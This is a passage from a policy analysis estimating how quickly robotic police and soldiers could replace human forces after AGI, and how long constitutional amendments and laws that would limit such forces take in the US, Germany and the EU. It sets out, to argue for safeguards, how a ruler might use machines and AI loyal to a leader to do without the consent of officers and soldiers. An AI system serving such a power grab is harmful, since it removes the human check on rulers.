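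75,000 × 3.75 ≈ 280,000 robots

The country could then never fully replace its force with fragile robots, even for an ordinary day. Longer-lasting machines would help because fewer would be in the workshop and fewer would need replacing.

The robot counts are probably too high in one respect, because many police officers and soldiers work at desks and AGI could do that work without robots. If a third of the force does desk work, the number of robots needed falls by a third.

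The 5% share is a guess for a country that buys its robots abroad, and a country that makes its own could get a much larger share. Gizchina's *China’s Humanoid Robot Production Set for Massive 94% Growth in 2025* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected two Chinese makers, Unitree and AgiBot, to account for nearly 80% of shipments. With half of the world's output, the invented country would need between nine months and two and a half years. But a real country that makes that many robots would probably be large and have more officers and soldiers to replace.

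### What police and military robots do now

Hangzhou's 15 traffic robots are among the clearest examples of robots in police service. Each is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kg and moves on wheels. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that they have no guns and can't arrest anyone. They spot riders without helmets and vehicles over the stop line, politely ask them to comply, and make arm signals in time with the traffic lights. If a rider ignores three reminders, the robot sends a record to a police centre, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). An officer there decides what to do. Popa points out that this keeps the scheme within Chinese law, which gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment.

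SUPCON Information, which makes the robots, says that by August the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped to cut the monthly number of helmetless riders and stop-line violations by more than 40%. Reuters, whose story AsiaOne carried, could not verify this. SUPCON also says that the robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. If one warning in twenty were wrong, about 8,500 of the warnings would have been mistaken. Such mistakes do little harm when the penalty is a polite reminder over a loudspeaker, but the same error rate would be a scandal if the robots made arrests.

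The robots also seem to work much less than they could. People's Daily reported in late June that the squad had worked 647.7 hours since 1 May. That is about 43 hours for each of the 15 robots in about eight weeks, or less than an hour a day, unless the count was already some weeks old. They had been issuing a warning every 103 seconds on duty. If they kept up that rate, the 170,000 warnings reported in August represent about 4,900 hours, or roughly three hours a day for each robot. The estimates above assumed that a fragile robot would work eight hours a day.

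Nearly 50 of SUPCON's robots were in use in about eight cities in August, and the company expected almost 200 by the end of the year. Both numbers are small for a country whose factories make tens of thousands of humanoids a year.

Armies are at an earlier stage. The US Army used its xTechHumanoid competition to find out how mature commercial humanoids are and how they might take over dangerous or exhausting work from soldiers. InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) reports that the competition drew 103 entries and that nine finalists showed their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Of the five winners, only the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition offered a whole humanoid, an armoured machine that combines AI with human control. The others won with power supplies (two winners), touch sensors for fingertips, and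 software that turns a commander's intentions into instructions for robots.

The military group that runs the U.S. Army's humanoid robot competition will next work on power and energy limits that could hinder the use of humanoids and other robots in operations, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026). The funding is modest, with $75,000 for a winning humanoid and a pool of $1.25 million for all follow-on contracts, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, reported that the Pentagon also plans a joint demonstration of unmanned ground vehicles in North Dakota in mid-October.

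The longest record comes from American security robots, and it is discouraging. Proof News, an investigative outlet whose work 404 Media published, found at least 21 deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. New York City let a trial in the Times Square subway station lapse in 2024. San Antonio's airport tried a robot for a month and found that it struggled to scan badges, navigate and respond to door alarms. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial after less than ten months. Knutsson (2026), in *Ohio robot cop retires after zero arrests*, puts the city's spending at more than $67,000. Knightscope, which made all three robots, has since bought a company that supplies human guards.

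### Which parts of the job robots can do

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review sorts tasks by how far robots have progressed on them. Robots are most advanced at moving around, and already deliver food in several cities and inspect infrastructure in remote places. Handling objects is much harder, and apart from simple jobs in controlled settings, most of it was still confined to the laboratory. Warehouse robots that unload boxes work more than 99% of the time, because the building can be arranged to suit them. A humanoid from Figure sorted packages for an hour with over 95% accuracy, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. One company's robot could unlock a door with a key, but it took about five times as long as a person, and nobody had shown that it could open a different door.

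Rivière and Denain call this ability to cope with new places and objects "transfer", and they consider achieving it the main obstacle for most uses. It is a serious obstacle for police work, since an officer who enters a house has usually never seen it before. Arresting a person is also very different from warehouse work. The robot has to hold a struggling person without injuring them, in a place nobody prepared, while other people may be trying to stop it.

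Guarding and watching demand much less of a robot. To patrol a fence, film a crowd or block a doorway, it mostly needs to move about and recognise what it sees. That may be nearly enough for a core force in a coup, because armed machines could deter people from entering a building without touching them. The force would still have to be reliable. If 3,000 robots each made 100 decisions a day and got 5% wrong, they would make 15,000 mistakes a day. At the 99.9% accuracy that some warehouse robots may reach, they would make 300 a day, and some of those mistakes would involve weapons.

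Robot software is improving quickly, so these results are already somewhat out of date. AGI would help most with recognising situations, planning and adapting to new places, which is where the San Antonio robot failed. It would help less with weak batteries, worn joints and the rain and strong sunlight that SUPCON admits can interfere with cameras.

### Many machines and a small human force

A ruler doesn't need robots that can make arrests if enough people are still willing to make them. Machines could watch, patrol and guard, and a small human force could do the rest. Hangzhou already divides the work similarly. A deputy head of the local traffic police told People's Daily that the robots handle routine work so that officers can deal with accidents and emergencies.

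If machines took over nine tenths of the work in the invented country, the ruler would need 30,000 willing officers and soldiers instead of 300,000. Even if most of the force would refuse an unlawful order, it could still contain 30,000 people who would obey, and the ruler could pick them. Factories already make the machines for this in large numbers and can quickly make more. Denain and Rivière point out that makers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, started in small workshops and were producing more than 2 million a year during the war in Ukraine. Better surveillance would also mean fewer protests to disperse. Forethought argues that AI loyal to a leader could greatly strengthen surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents even if the military deployed no AI.

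The abandoned security robots fit this argument because they worked as mobile cameras, even though they caught few criminals. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor quoted by 404 Media, called them "an alluring form of surveillance as a service", though he doubts that they prevent or solve crime better than people do. A government that mainly wants to know who attended a protest might be satisfied with surveillance alone.

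The arrangement is weakest against a mass uprising. If each post takes four officers to staff, a force of 30,000 has 7,500 on duty at a time. Protests in 50 cities would leave 150 for each. The officers could arrest organisers one at a time but couldn't clear the squares, so the ruler would have to send armed machines against crowds. Machines that can't hold people have few options between warning them and hurting them, which makes restraint difficult, and bloodshed has often failed to keep rulers in power.

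The 30,000 people could also still refuse orders. They would know how much the ruler depended on them and could demand a lot in return for their loyalty. Partial automation therefore weakens the human check on the ruler without removing it, and a government could begin automating before AGI, using machines it can buy now.

### What slows deployment

Turning robots into a working force takes time after they are built. Engineers must test them and fit them into police or army routines, somebody has to repair them, the law has to allow them to use force, and the public may object. How much each of these lengthens the lag depends on whether it would still apply after AGI and whether it would constrain a ruler determined to have the robots.

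Enforcement robots would probably still need testing. The Hangzhou robots can't touch anyone, yet they took 11 months to develop, from June 2025 until they went on duty on 1 May 2026, with studies at 28 junctions and four rounds of major upgrades. AGI could do much of the design work and test the software in simulation, but somebody would still have to run the machines in bad weather and on rough ground. A ruler in a hurry could skip some of this testing and accept more accidents.

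Repairs would also take time to arrange. A force spread across a country needs workshops, spare parts and mechanics, or robots that can do the mechanics' work. A core force in the capital needs only a few workshops, which a ruler could staff with loyal people.

Law matters a great deal in a country where courts and police obey it. China's traffic robots are harmless because a rule allows only officers to use coercion, but the government that made the rule could change it. Exports face further delays. An executive at AiMOGA, another Chinese maker, said police robots sold abroad would have to work with local police computer systems, obtain certificates and comply with data-protection rules.

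Public refusal has worked at least once, in 2021, when the New York Police Department ended its lease on a Boston Dynamics robotic dog after an outcry. The people who make robots can also refuse. 404 Media reports that Hyundai, which controls Boston Dynamics, has faced rolling strikes at its Korean car plants over its plans for humanoid robots. These protests work because police departments answer to elected officials and companies need their workers. They could slow the build-up of a robot force, but would have much less effect on a ruler who already had one.

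Most of the 13 abandoned American programmes probably provide little evidence about the years after AGI. Cities dropped the robots because they navigated badly, produced no arrests or cost too much. Better software would fix much of the first two problems, and a ruler who wants protection from a revolt would not judge a robot by how many tickets it issued.

A core force could therefore be ready within a few months to two years of AGI. The short end requires that today's robot bodies are good enough, or that the military already has a fleet. Testing, training and fitting weapons account for most of the additional time in the longer estimates. Full replacement in the invented country would take three to five and a half years based on the production figures alone, plus any time needed to develop robot bodies that can make an arrest. Testing would add little, since engineers can do it while the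 factories expand. A cautious planner should base the estimate on the smallest force that would let a ruler govern without consent, which means planning for a lag of about one year.

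## Timing a constitutional amendment

An ordinary majority can't repeal a constitutional amendment, so a limit on robotic force is safer in a constitution than in an ordinary law. How long an amendment takes depends heavily on the country. Germany changed its constitution in 15 days in March 2025, while the American procedure usually takes years when it succeeds at all.

In the United States, a member of Congress introduces the proposal, and two-thirds of each house must vote for it. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it. State legislatures normally do this, though Congress can ask for state conventions instead, as it did for the 21st Amendment, which ended Prohibition. *Proposals to Amend the U.S. Constitution* (Leubsdorf, 2024) describes another route, never used, in which two-thirds of the state legislatures call a convention to propose amendments. The president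 doesn't sign amendments and can't veto them, which helps reformers who want to limit a president.

### Getting through Congress

Nearly all proposed amendments fail in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Measures Proposed to Amend the Constitution* counts about 11,985 proposals between 1789 and January 2025. Congress sent 33 to the states, which ratified 27.

33 ÷ 11,985 ≈ 0.28%, or one in 363

27 ÷ 11,985 ≈ 0.23%, or one in 444

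These odds understate a serious proposal's chances, because members often introduce identical resolutions on a popular subject and the total counts each one. The recent record is a better reason for pessimism. The National Constitution Center's *Newly proposed constitutional amendments face steep challenges* counts more than 1,400 proposals since 1992, none of which won two-thirds of both houses. The last proposal to win that much support, according to the Pew Research Center (2018), was a 1978 amendment to give residents of Washington, D.C., voting representation in Congress. Only 16 states ratified it.

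USAFacts, which publishes government data, notes that ratifications come in clusters. The states ratified four amendments between 1913 and 1920 and four more between 1961 and 1971, but none in the six decades between 1804 and 1865. A reformer who starts during such a gap may have to wait.

Some famous amendments took decades to succeed after they were first formally proposed. A senator introduced the text of the women's suffrage amendment in 1878, and Congress passed it in 1919. Members of Congress began proposing a lower voting age in 1942, 29 years before the 26th Amendment.

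A shock can shorten this stage. According to the National Archives' *Amending the Constitution*, Republicans won Congress in 1946 and wanted to stop any future president from serving as long as Franklin Roosevelt. In February 1947, the House passed the 22nd Amendment, which limits presidents to two terms. After John F. Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, Congress took about 19 months to agree on the 25th Amendment, which covers presidents who die or can't do the job.

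Once one house of Congress has voted for an amendment, the other usually follows soon. On 17 occasions, Congress has sent the states amendments that they later ratified, and on 13 of those the two houses voted within seven weeks of each other. The longest gap was 11 months, for the 17th Amendment, on the election of senators. The official dates are in the Senate Manual, available on the government's document site, govinfo.

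### Ratification by the states

The average time to ratify a constitutional amendment is usually given as 617 days, a figure Huckabee (1997) calculated for Congress's research service in *Ratification of Amendments to the U.S. Constitution*. It excludes the 27th Amendment, on congressional pay, which took 202 years. It also counts the Bill of Rights ten times, although its ten amendments completed ratification together after 811 days. Counting them once lowers the average to 515 days and gives a median of 342.

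Published summaries contain errors, so counting from the official dates is safer. Huckabee's summary lists the ratification time for the 22nd Amendment as three years and nine months, but the table in the same report lists 1,439 days, which is two months longer. The Senate Manual dates the final vote in Congress three days later than the table does, which reduces the count to 1,436 days. The National Archives lists 811 days for the 11th Amendment, but ratification took 340.

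By the official dates, nine amendments took less than a year.

| Ratified within | Of the 27 ratified amendments | Of 18, counting the Bill of Rights once | Of 24 sent to the states, counting the Bill of Rights once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 years | 48% | 72% | 54% |
| 4 years | 96% | 94% | 71% |

The last column is the most useful for planning because it includes the six amendments that the states never ratified. The other two columns have survivorship bias because they include only proposals that succeeded. Even the last column covers only amendments that Congress had already passed.

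The time of year also affects how quickly states ratify. Congress sent the 23rd Amendment, which gave Washington, D.C., votes in presidential elections, to the states in June 1960. Only three ratified it that year. Another 35 did so in ten weeks between January and March 1961, when legislatures were in session. Congress passed the 26th Amendment in March 1971, and five states ratified it the same day.

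The closest precedents for a limit on robotic force took longer to ratify than the median amendment. The Bill of Rights, which restricts how the government may quarter soldiers and search homes, took 811 days. The 22nd Amendment, which limits presidential terms, took longer than any other except the 27th. Eighteen states ratified it within two months, but only six more did so in the next three and a half years. The last 12 states needed ratified it in early 1951. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a president's own party has a reason to reject limits on the president.

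### The failure of the Equal Rights Amendment

An amendment can have overwhelming support in Congress and still fail. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would guarantee women equal legal rights, was first introduced in 1923. The House passed a version by 354 votes to 24 in October 1971, and the Senate passed the same text by 84 to 8 in March 1972. Congress gave the states seven years to ratify it and later extended the deadline to 1982. Huckabee counts 35 ratifications, three fewer than needed. Three more states voted to ratify the amendment decades later, but Leubsdorf still lists it as unratified.

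Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution* blames both the difficulty of the procedure and the Supreme Court, whose decisions during the 1970s made it harder to argue that the amendment would change much in law. A limit on robotic force could lose support in the same way. If an ordinary law restricted police robots, legislators might decide they no longer needed an amendment, and a later government could repeal the law.

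The procedure also favours opponents. They need only 13 states, and in almost every state they need to win only one of the legislature's two chambers. Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* reports that Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2% of the population could block an amendment. Presumably he was counting bare majorities in the smallest states.

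### Why the 26th Amendment took 100 days

The 26th Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, was ratified faster than any other. The National Constitution Center's *Just which state ratified the 26th Amendment?* (2021) explains how this happened. In 1970 Congress lowered the voting age by ordinary law. That December the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the law could apply to federal elections but not to state and local ones, so states would have had to keep two sets of voting records.

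An amendment was the simplest way to resolve the confusion, and the 1972 election gave the states a deadline. The public also favoured lowering the voting age to 18, since the country was sending 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. The Senate Manual lists no state that rejected the amendment. The states completed ratification 192 days after the court's ruling.

A limit on robotic force might start in a similar way. Suppose Congress restricted armed robots by law and a court held that the law could bind federal agencies but not state police. Federal and local robots in the same city would then follow different rules, and an amendment could set one rule for both. But having two sets of robot rules would probably trouble state officials less than running two electoral rolls.

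The other conditions look harder to repeat. Everybody knew when the 1972 election would be, while forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the 2050s. No organised group lost very much when the voting age was lowered. Presidents, police chiefs and manufacturers would all lose something under a limit on robots, and opponents could argue that it would weaken the country in a war. Police unions might support it, since the robots could replace their members. The text would also be harder to write, because the 26th Amendment had to do little more than set an age, but a limit on robots would have to cover remote-controlled drones, unarmed machines that watch crowds, and machines not yet invented.

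The time from a shock to ratification is therefore a better guide than the 100-day record. It was about six months for the 26th Amendment, a little over three years for the 25th and a little over four for the 22nd. All three succeeded, so these times apply to amendments that the states are willing to ratify.

### Between ratification and first use

An amendment may have no effect on the day the states ratify it. The 18th Amendment, which introduced Prohibition, took effect a year after ratification. The 22nd, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, exempted Harry Truman, the president in office when Congress proposed it. It first kept a president, Dwight Eisenhower, from running again in 1960, 13 years after Congress sent it to the states. Exempting the incumbent makes a term limit easier to pass, but the same exemption in an amendment limiting robotic police and soldiers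 would leave the current president free to build a robotic force.

The wording also affects the delay. Courts could apply a plain ban on armed police robots as soon as it took effect. If the amendment relied on a special court or a team of inspectors, Congress would first have to pass a law creating it.

### Constitutions that legislatures can amend alone

Some countries let their national legislature amend the constitution without asking voters or regional parliaments. In Germany an amendment needs two-thirds of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two-thirds of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments.

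In 2009 Germany wrote a limit on government borrowing, known as the debt brake, into its constitution. After the February 2025 election, the parties that expected to govern wanted to loosen it, mainly to spend more on defence. *New majority in the German Bundestag*, a briefing by the law firm Noerr, explains why the outgoing Bundestag had to vote on the amendment before the new one convened. The AfD and the Left Party would together have enough seats in the new Bundestag to block it.

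The two largest party groups introduced the bill on 10 March (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 109, 115 und 143h)*, 2025). They still needed the Greens' votes and won them by negotiation, according to the Warsaw research centre OSW (2025). Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025) reports that 512 members voted for the amendment on 18 March and that the Bundesrat approved it three days later. Members of four other parties had unsuccessfully asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the special session. The amendment came into force on 25 March, the day after the government published it in the official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 109, 115 und 143h)*, 2025).

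The German amendment took 15 days from proposal to entry into force. An academic editorial, *Rewriting the German fundamental law in a blitz*, dates the plan to the first days of March, so the informal stage added only about a week. Part of the package still had to wait, because the amendment left the details of a €500 billion investment fund to an ordinary law.

By 2018, India had amended its constitution 101 times in nearly 69 years, according to Pew Research Center, or about once every eight months.

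### Whether the written rules decide the speed

Germany's written rules don't fully explain how quickly it amends its constitution. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes a ranking that put the German and US constitutions level, among the hardest to amend. Japan's 1946 constitution was in the same group and was not amended in its first 75 years.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) compares countries statistically and finds that amendment culture, measured by how often a country amended its previous constitution, predicts amendments better than the amendment rule does. Countries that required larger majorities did not amend less often. The culture measure predicts few amendments for the United States, which never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation.

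*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* defends written rules as an explanation for how often countries amend their constitutions. It treats national habits as random noise that averages out across many countries, and tests this idea in a computer simulation. The simulation assumes that stricter rules reduce the number of amendments, with a true effect of −0.6, and adds a lot of noise. The estimated effect is about −1.6 with ten simulated countries but −0.62 with 100, so researchers can detect the effect of the rules if they study enough countries.

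This doesn't help a planner in one country very much, because the rules explain only about 6% of the differences among the 100 countries in the same simulation. That figure depends on how much noise the simulation includes, so it is an illustration rather than a measurement. Still, a planner should probably look first at how often the country has amended its constitution in recent decades, and at whether the parties in favour have the votes.

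### Writing a whole new constitution

Replacing a constitution can take less time than amending the American one. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, timed the making of 148 constitutions drawn at random from all national constitutions since 1789. The median time was 10 months and the average was 16, with a standard deviation of 22. American officials drafted the basic form of Japan's 1946 constitution in little more than a week, and the whole process took eight months. Myanmar's military government took 17 years to produce its 2008 constitution.

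These times leave out years of earlier campaigning, because Ginsburg and colleagues usually count from when a government announces a new constitution or when the drafters are elected or first meet. The sample also includes only adopted constitutions. About half of new constitutions follow within three years of a war, a coup or another crisis, and a stable democracy that wants to limit robots is unlikely to write an entirely new one.

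The fastest cases are also discouraging. In Romania, a new cabinet took power on 12 February 1938 and announced that it would have a new constitution drafted. Voters had to declare their choice aloud in a referendum held under a state of siege, and the king promulgated the constitution on 27 February. The process took 15 days, as long as the German amendment, and brought in a royal dictatorship.

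Ginsburg and colleagues found that constitutions written mainly by the executive gave legislatures significantly less power. Maboudi and co-authors studied new constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011, and found that the level of democracy rose afterwards in 62 countries but fell or stayed the same in 70. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half of constitutions survive more than nine years, so a constitutional limit on robotic police and soldiers could disappear before a government had enough of them for the limit to matter.

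### How an easy procedure can remove a check

The German amendment of March 2025 loosened an existing check. The debt brake had limited government borrowing for 16 years, and the parties took 15 days to exempt most defence spending above 1% of GDP. A future government could use that exemption to borrow money for robots.

Three months earlier, the same outgoing Bundestag had used the same procedure to protect a check on power. On 19 December 2024 it passed the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024), which amended the constitution to state that the Federal Constitutional Court's decisions bind every other court and public authority.

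If two-thirds of a parliament can ban robotic police in 15 days, a later two-thirds can lift the ban just as fast, well before the first robots arrive. The ban is safe only while its supporters hold more than a third of the seats in at least one house. It therefore gives good protection where no party comes near two-thirds of the seats, but almost none where the ruler's party already has that many.

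The American procedure is slower for both adopting and repealing an amendment, but repeal is still possible. The states took 394 days to ratify Prohibition and, 14 years later, 288 days to repeal it. A president who wanted to repeal an amendment limiting robots would need the agreement of two-thirds of Congress and 38 states, and could not order any of them to agree.

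## Timing a major law

A law usually needs only an ordinary majority, so a limit on robotic police and soldiers should come faster as a law than as a constitutional amendment. In the United States, however, the president can veto a bill, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. A law that restrains an unwilling president therefore needs as many votes in Congress as an amendment, although the states don't have to ratify it.

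A law passes through six stages. In the agenda stage, politicians come to accept that a problem deserves a law. In the drafting stage, officials or legislators write the text. Passage runs from the formal proposal to the final vote or signature. The law then enters into force, agencies write detailed rules to fill the gaps legislators left, and finally an authority can act against anyone who breaks the law. The first two stages use up the head start, and the other four make up the building time.

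### Getting a bill through Congress

Most bills in the US Congress never get a vote. Heidenreich's *US 117th Congress Data Exploration* covers 15,231 bills and joint resolutions from the Congress that sat from January 2021 to January 2023. Of these, 1,012 got a vote and 365 (2.4%) became law. A limit on robots would probably come under armed forces or crime. In that Congress, 5.6% of armed forces bills, a category that includes veterans' benefits, and 3.4% of crime bills became law. These rates somewhat understate a proposal's chances, because legislators often copy the text of a stalled bill into a larger one that passes.

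Bills that do pass can move quickly. Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, studied more than 2,200 important bills from 1949 to 2010. They found that divided government, in which the president's party doesn't control both houses, adds about 60 days on average. The delay appears only when the parties are moderately or highly polarised. Their full paper, *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process* (2015), counts a bill as important if it ranked in the top quarter for coverage in the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress. It measures a failed bill's delay only up to the end of the two-year session, when all unfinished bills die, so the 60 days leave out the years that sponsors lose when they have to start again.

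*Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* covers all 17,663 public laws of that period and finds that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%. It had no substantive effect on laws that were important but not landmarks. A narrow limit on police robots might be one of these lesser laws, but a broad law on AI probably would not.

Hughes and Carlson's example of a slow law is the Affordable Care Act, the health reform that Barack Obama signed in March 2010, 187 days after the bill's introduction in September 2009. (Their article misprints the year of introduction as 2010.) That count starts late, because House Democrats had already introduced their own health bill in July. The September bill was originally about tax relief for service members buying homes, and the Senate replaced its text with the health reform. Counting from July makes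 the passage stage 252 days.

Congress took about eight months to pass the Affordable Care Act after the bill was introduced in July 2009. States, agencies and insurers then needed almost four years to prepare. The law's insurance marketplaces and subsidies began to provide coverage in January 2014, four and a half years after the bill was introduced.

### Writing the detailed rules

American laws often leave the details to a federal agency, which normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and then issues a final rule. Agencies rarely keep good records of how long this takes. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 randomly chosen rules from four agencies. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was small, did not represent all agencies and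 included only finished rules, not those that agencies abandoned.

The average varied widely by agency. Towns (2009), a letter from the congressman who had requested the study, gives averages of about one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, 5.5 years for the Environmental Protection Agency and seven for the Food and Drug Administration. The sample had four rules from each agency, so given the overall average, the Department of Transportation must have averaged roughly 2.5 years.

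The securities regulator is an independent agency, so its rules don't go through the White House office that reviews other agencies' drafts. Officials told GAO that this review adds time. It also gives the president's staff influence over the content. The office reviewed 12 rules in the sample and changed ten, including the text of the rule itself in five cases. A law meant to limit a president's robots would be weaker if the president's own staff could delay and rewrite the rules that implement it.

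Other studies give shorter times, partly because they count differently. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, which counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda. Rules with large economic effects took about 2.5 years on average, and those from the environmental agency took almost four. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 4.4 years when an agency asked for comments before drafting the rule. That extra step may cause delay, or agencies may use it mainly for difficult rules.

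Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes that slow rulemaking is a general problem. It puts the median time to complete a rule at 13 months, including some rules issued without an earlier proposal, and attributes long delays to particular agencies. It also found that the workplace safety agency completed only four rules in the period studied and took an average of a decade on each, because industry almost always fights its rules. Robot makers and police departments would have similar reasons to fight a limit on robots, so such a rule would probably take longer than the median.

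Congress can shorten this stage by leaving less to the agency. GAO reviewed 123 major rules that agencies issued without first publishing a proposal. In 84 cases, the agency cited a law that allowed or required it to skip that step, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for the usual process. If Congress wrote the ban itself, including definitions and penalties, an agency might have almost nothing to add.

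### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the same text. They can vote in several rounds, called readings, but usually settle everything in private negotiations first. European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) found that 86% of the proposals adopted between 2019 and 2024 passed at first reading and the other 14% early in the second. European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) puts the average time at 17 months for first-reading laws and 39 months for second-reading ones. Combining the figures gives an overall average of about 20 months:

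0.86 × 17 + 0.14 × 39 ≈ 20

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, passed at first reading but took 37 months, more than twice the average for laws passed at that stage. Most of the time needed to build this check on power comes after the final vote.

| Stage | Event | Date | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Ursula von der Leyen promises a law on AI | July 2019 | 1 year 9 months before |
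| Drafting | The Commission publishes a policy paper, then writes the bill | from February 2020 | 1 year 2 months before |
| Proposal | The Commission publishes the bill | April 2021 | 0 |
| Passage | The Council gives final approval | May 2024 | 3 years 1 month |
| Entry into force | The Act becomes law | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First duties | Bans on a few uses of AI apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
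| First enforcement | Authorities can fine those who break the bans | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Main duties | Rules for high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Last main duties | Rules for high-risk AI built into products apply | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

As a candidate for Commission president, von der Leyen promised to propose the law within her first 100 days in office. Her Commission took almost 17 months. Passage was slow partly because the technology changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, days before the governments agreed on their position, and Parliament then added duties for the companies behind such general-purpose models. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

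The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Companies that sell these systems must test them, document them and let people oversee them. Companies were relying on technical standards to define adequate testing, but the European standards bodies that the Commission had asked to write them were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. The law delayed the main group of duties by 16 months and those for AI in products by a year.

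The postponed dates could change again. The EU has already moved them once, which took about eight months, while passing the original Act took more than three years. A legal deadline is less likely to slip if it doesn't depend on other work being finished first.

### Why narrow bans are quicker

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Lawmakers added it after users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced a flood of sexualised pictures of real people around the new year. It took effect this month (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Even counting from the original proposal, the ban took just over a year to build. Companies had about four months to comply after the law entered into force. By comparison, companies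 with high-risk systems will have had at least 40 months.

A ban is quicker mainly because less work follows the vote. A company may need a technical standard to know how to make its hiring software "accurate" and "robust", but nobody needs one to stop selling a nudification app. The nudification ban also used what the AI Act had already created, including its fines and the national authorities that impose them. Amending an existing law can avoid much of the time it takes to set up enforcement for a new one.

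Police robots would have many more defenders than nudification apps did, so a better precedent is the AI Act's limit on police use of live facial recognition in public places. Parliament wanted a complete ban, while many governments wanted their police to keep the technology. The issue was among the last that negotiators settled, and the governments won exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and tracing suspects in serious crimes. The limit applied early, as the Act's other bans did, but that was still nearly four years after the Act was proposed. The governments also kept military and national security uses out of the Act.

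A narrow ban can take about a year if the legislature adds it to a bill already in progress and nobody powerful objects. When a government has to limit its own police, negotiating the text can take longer than the later steps. In a law on police or military robots, an exception for terrorism or riots would cover the occasions when a ruler most wants to use force.

### Laws made in emergencies

A crisis, such as an alarming incident with a robot, can make a legislature act much faster, but American history suggests that emergencies help governments seeking power more than reformers seeking to limit it. Eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department sent Congress a draft law. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance and investigative powers, 45 days after the attacks.

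In January 1975, after newspapers reported illegal spying on Americans, the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee documented decades of abuse. In October 1978, three years and nine months after the committee began, President Jimmy Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires a special court's approval for wiretaps aimed at foreign spies inside the country. The court's first judges did not take up their posts until 1979.

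A pattern in two laws could be a coincidence, so the table adds other laws that changed the government's power to fight, detain, spy or use soldiers at home.

| Law | Effect on the government's power | Event that prompted it | Time from event to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, 2001 | Widened | Attacks of 11 September | 7 days |
| Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, 1964 | Widened | Reported attacks on American warships | 8 days |
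| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Widened | Attacks of 11 September | 45 days |
| Change to the law on using troops at home, 2006 | Widened | Hurricane Katrina | nearly 14 months |
| Repeal of that change, 2008 | Limited | The 2006 change itself | 15 months |
| Detainee Treatment Act, 2005 | Limited | Photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison | 20 months |
| USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | Limited | Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance | 2 years |
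| War Powers Resolution, 1973 | Limited | Invasion of Cambodia | 3 years 6 months |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | Limited | Start of the Church Committee | 3 years 9 months |

Every law that limited the government took longer than every law that widened its power. The sample is small and made up of famous laws, not a random selection. The starting dates are also partly a matter of judgement, because an attack happens on one day while a scandal comes out slowly. The War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep troops in combat without Congress's approval, took more than nine years if counted from the 1964 resolution that let Lyndon Johnson escalate the Vietnam War. It took 188 days if counted from the day a member introduced the final text. Only a very generous choice of dates would bring the laws that limited the government anywhere near seven or eight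 days.

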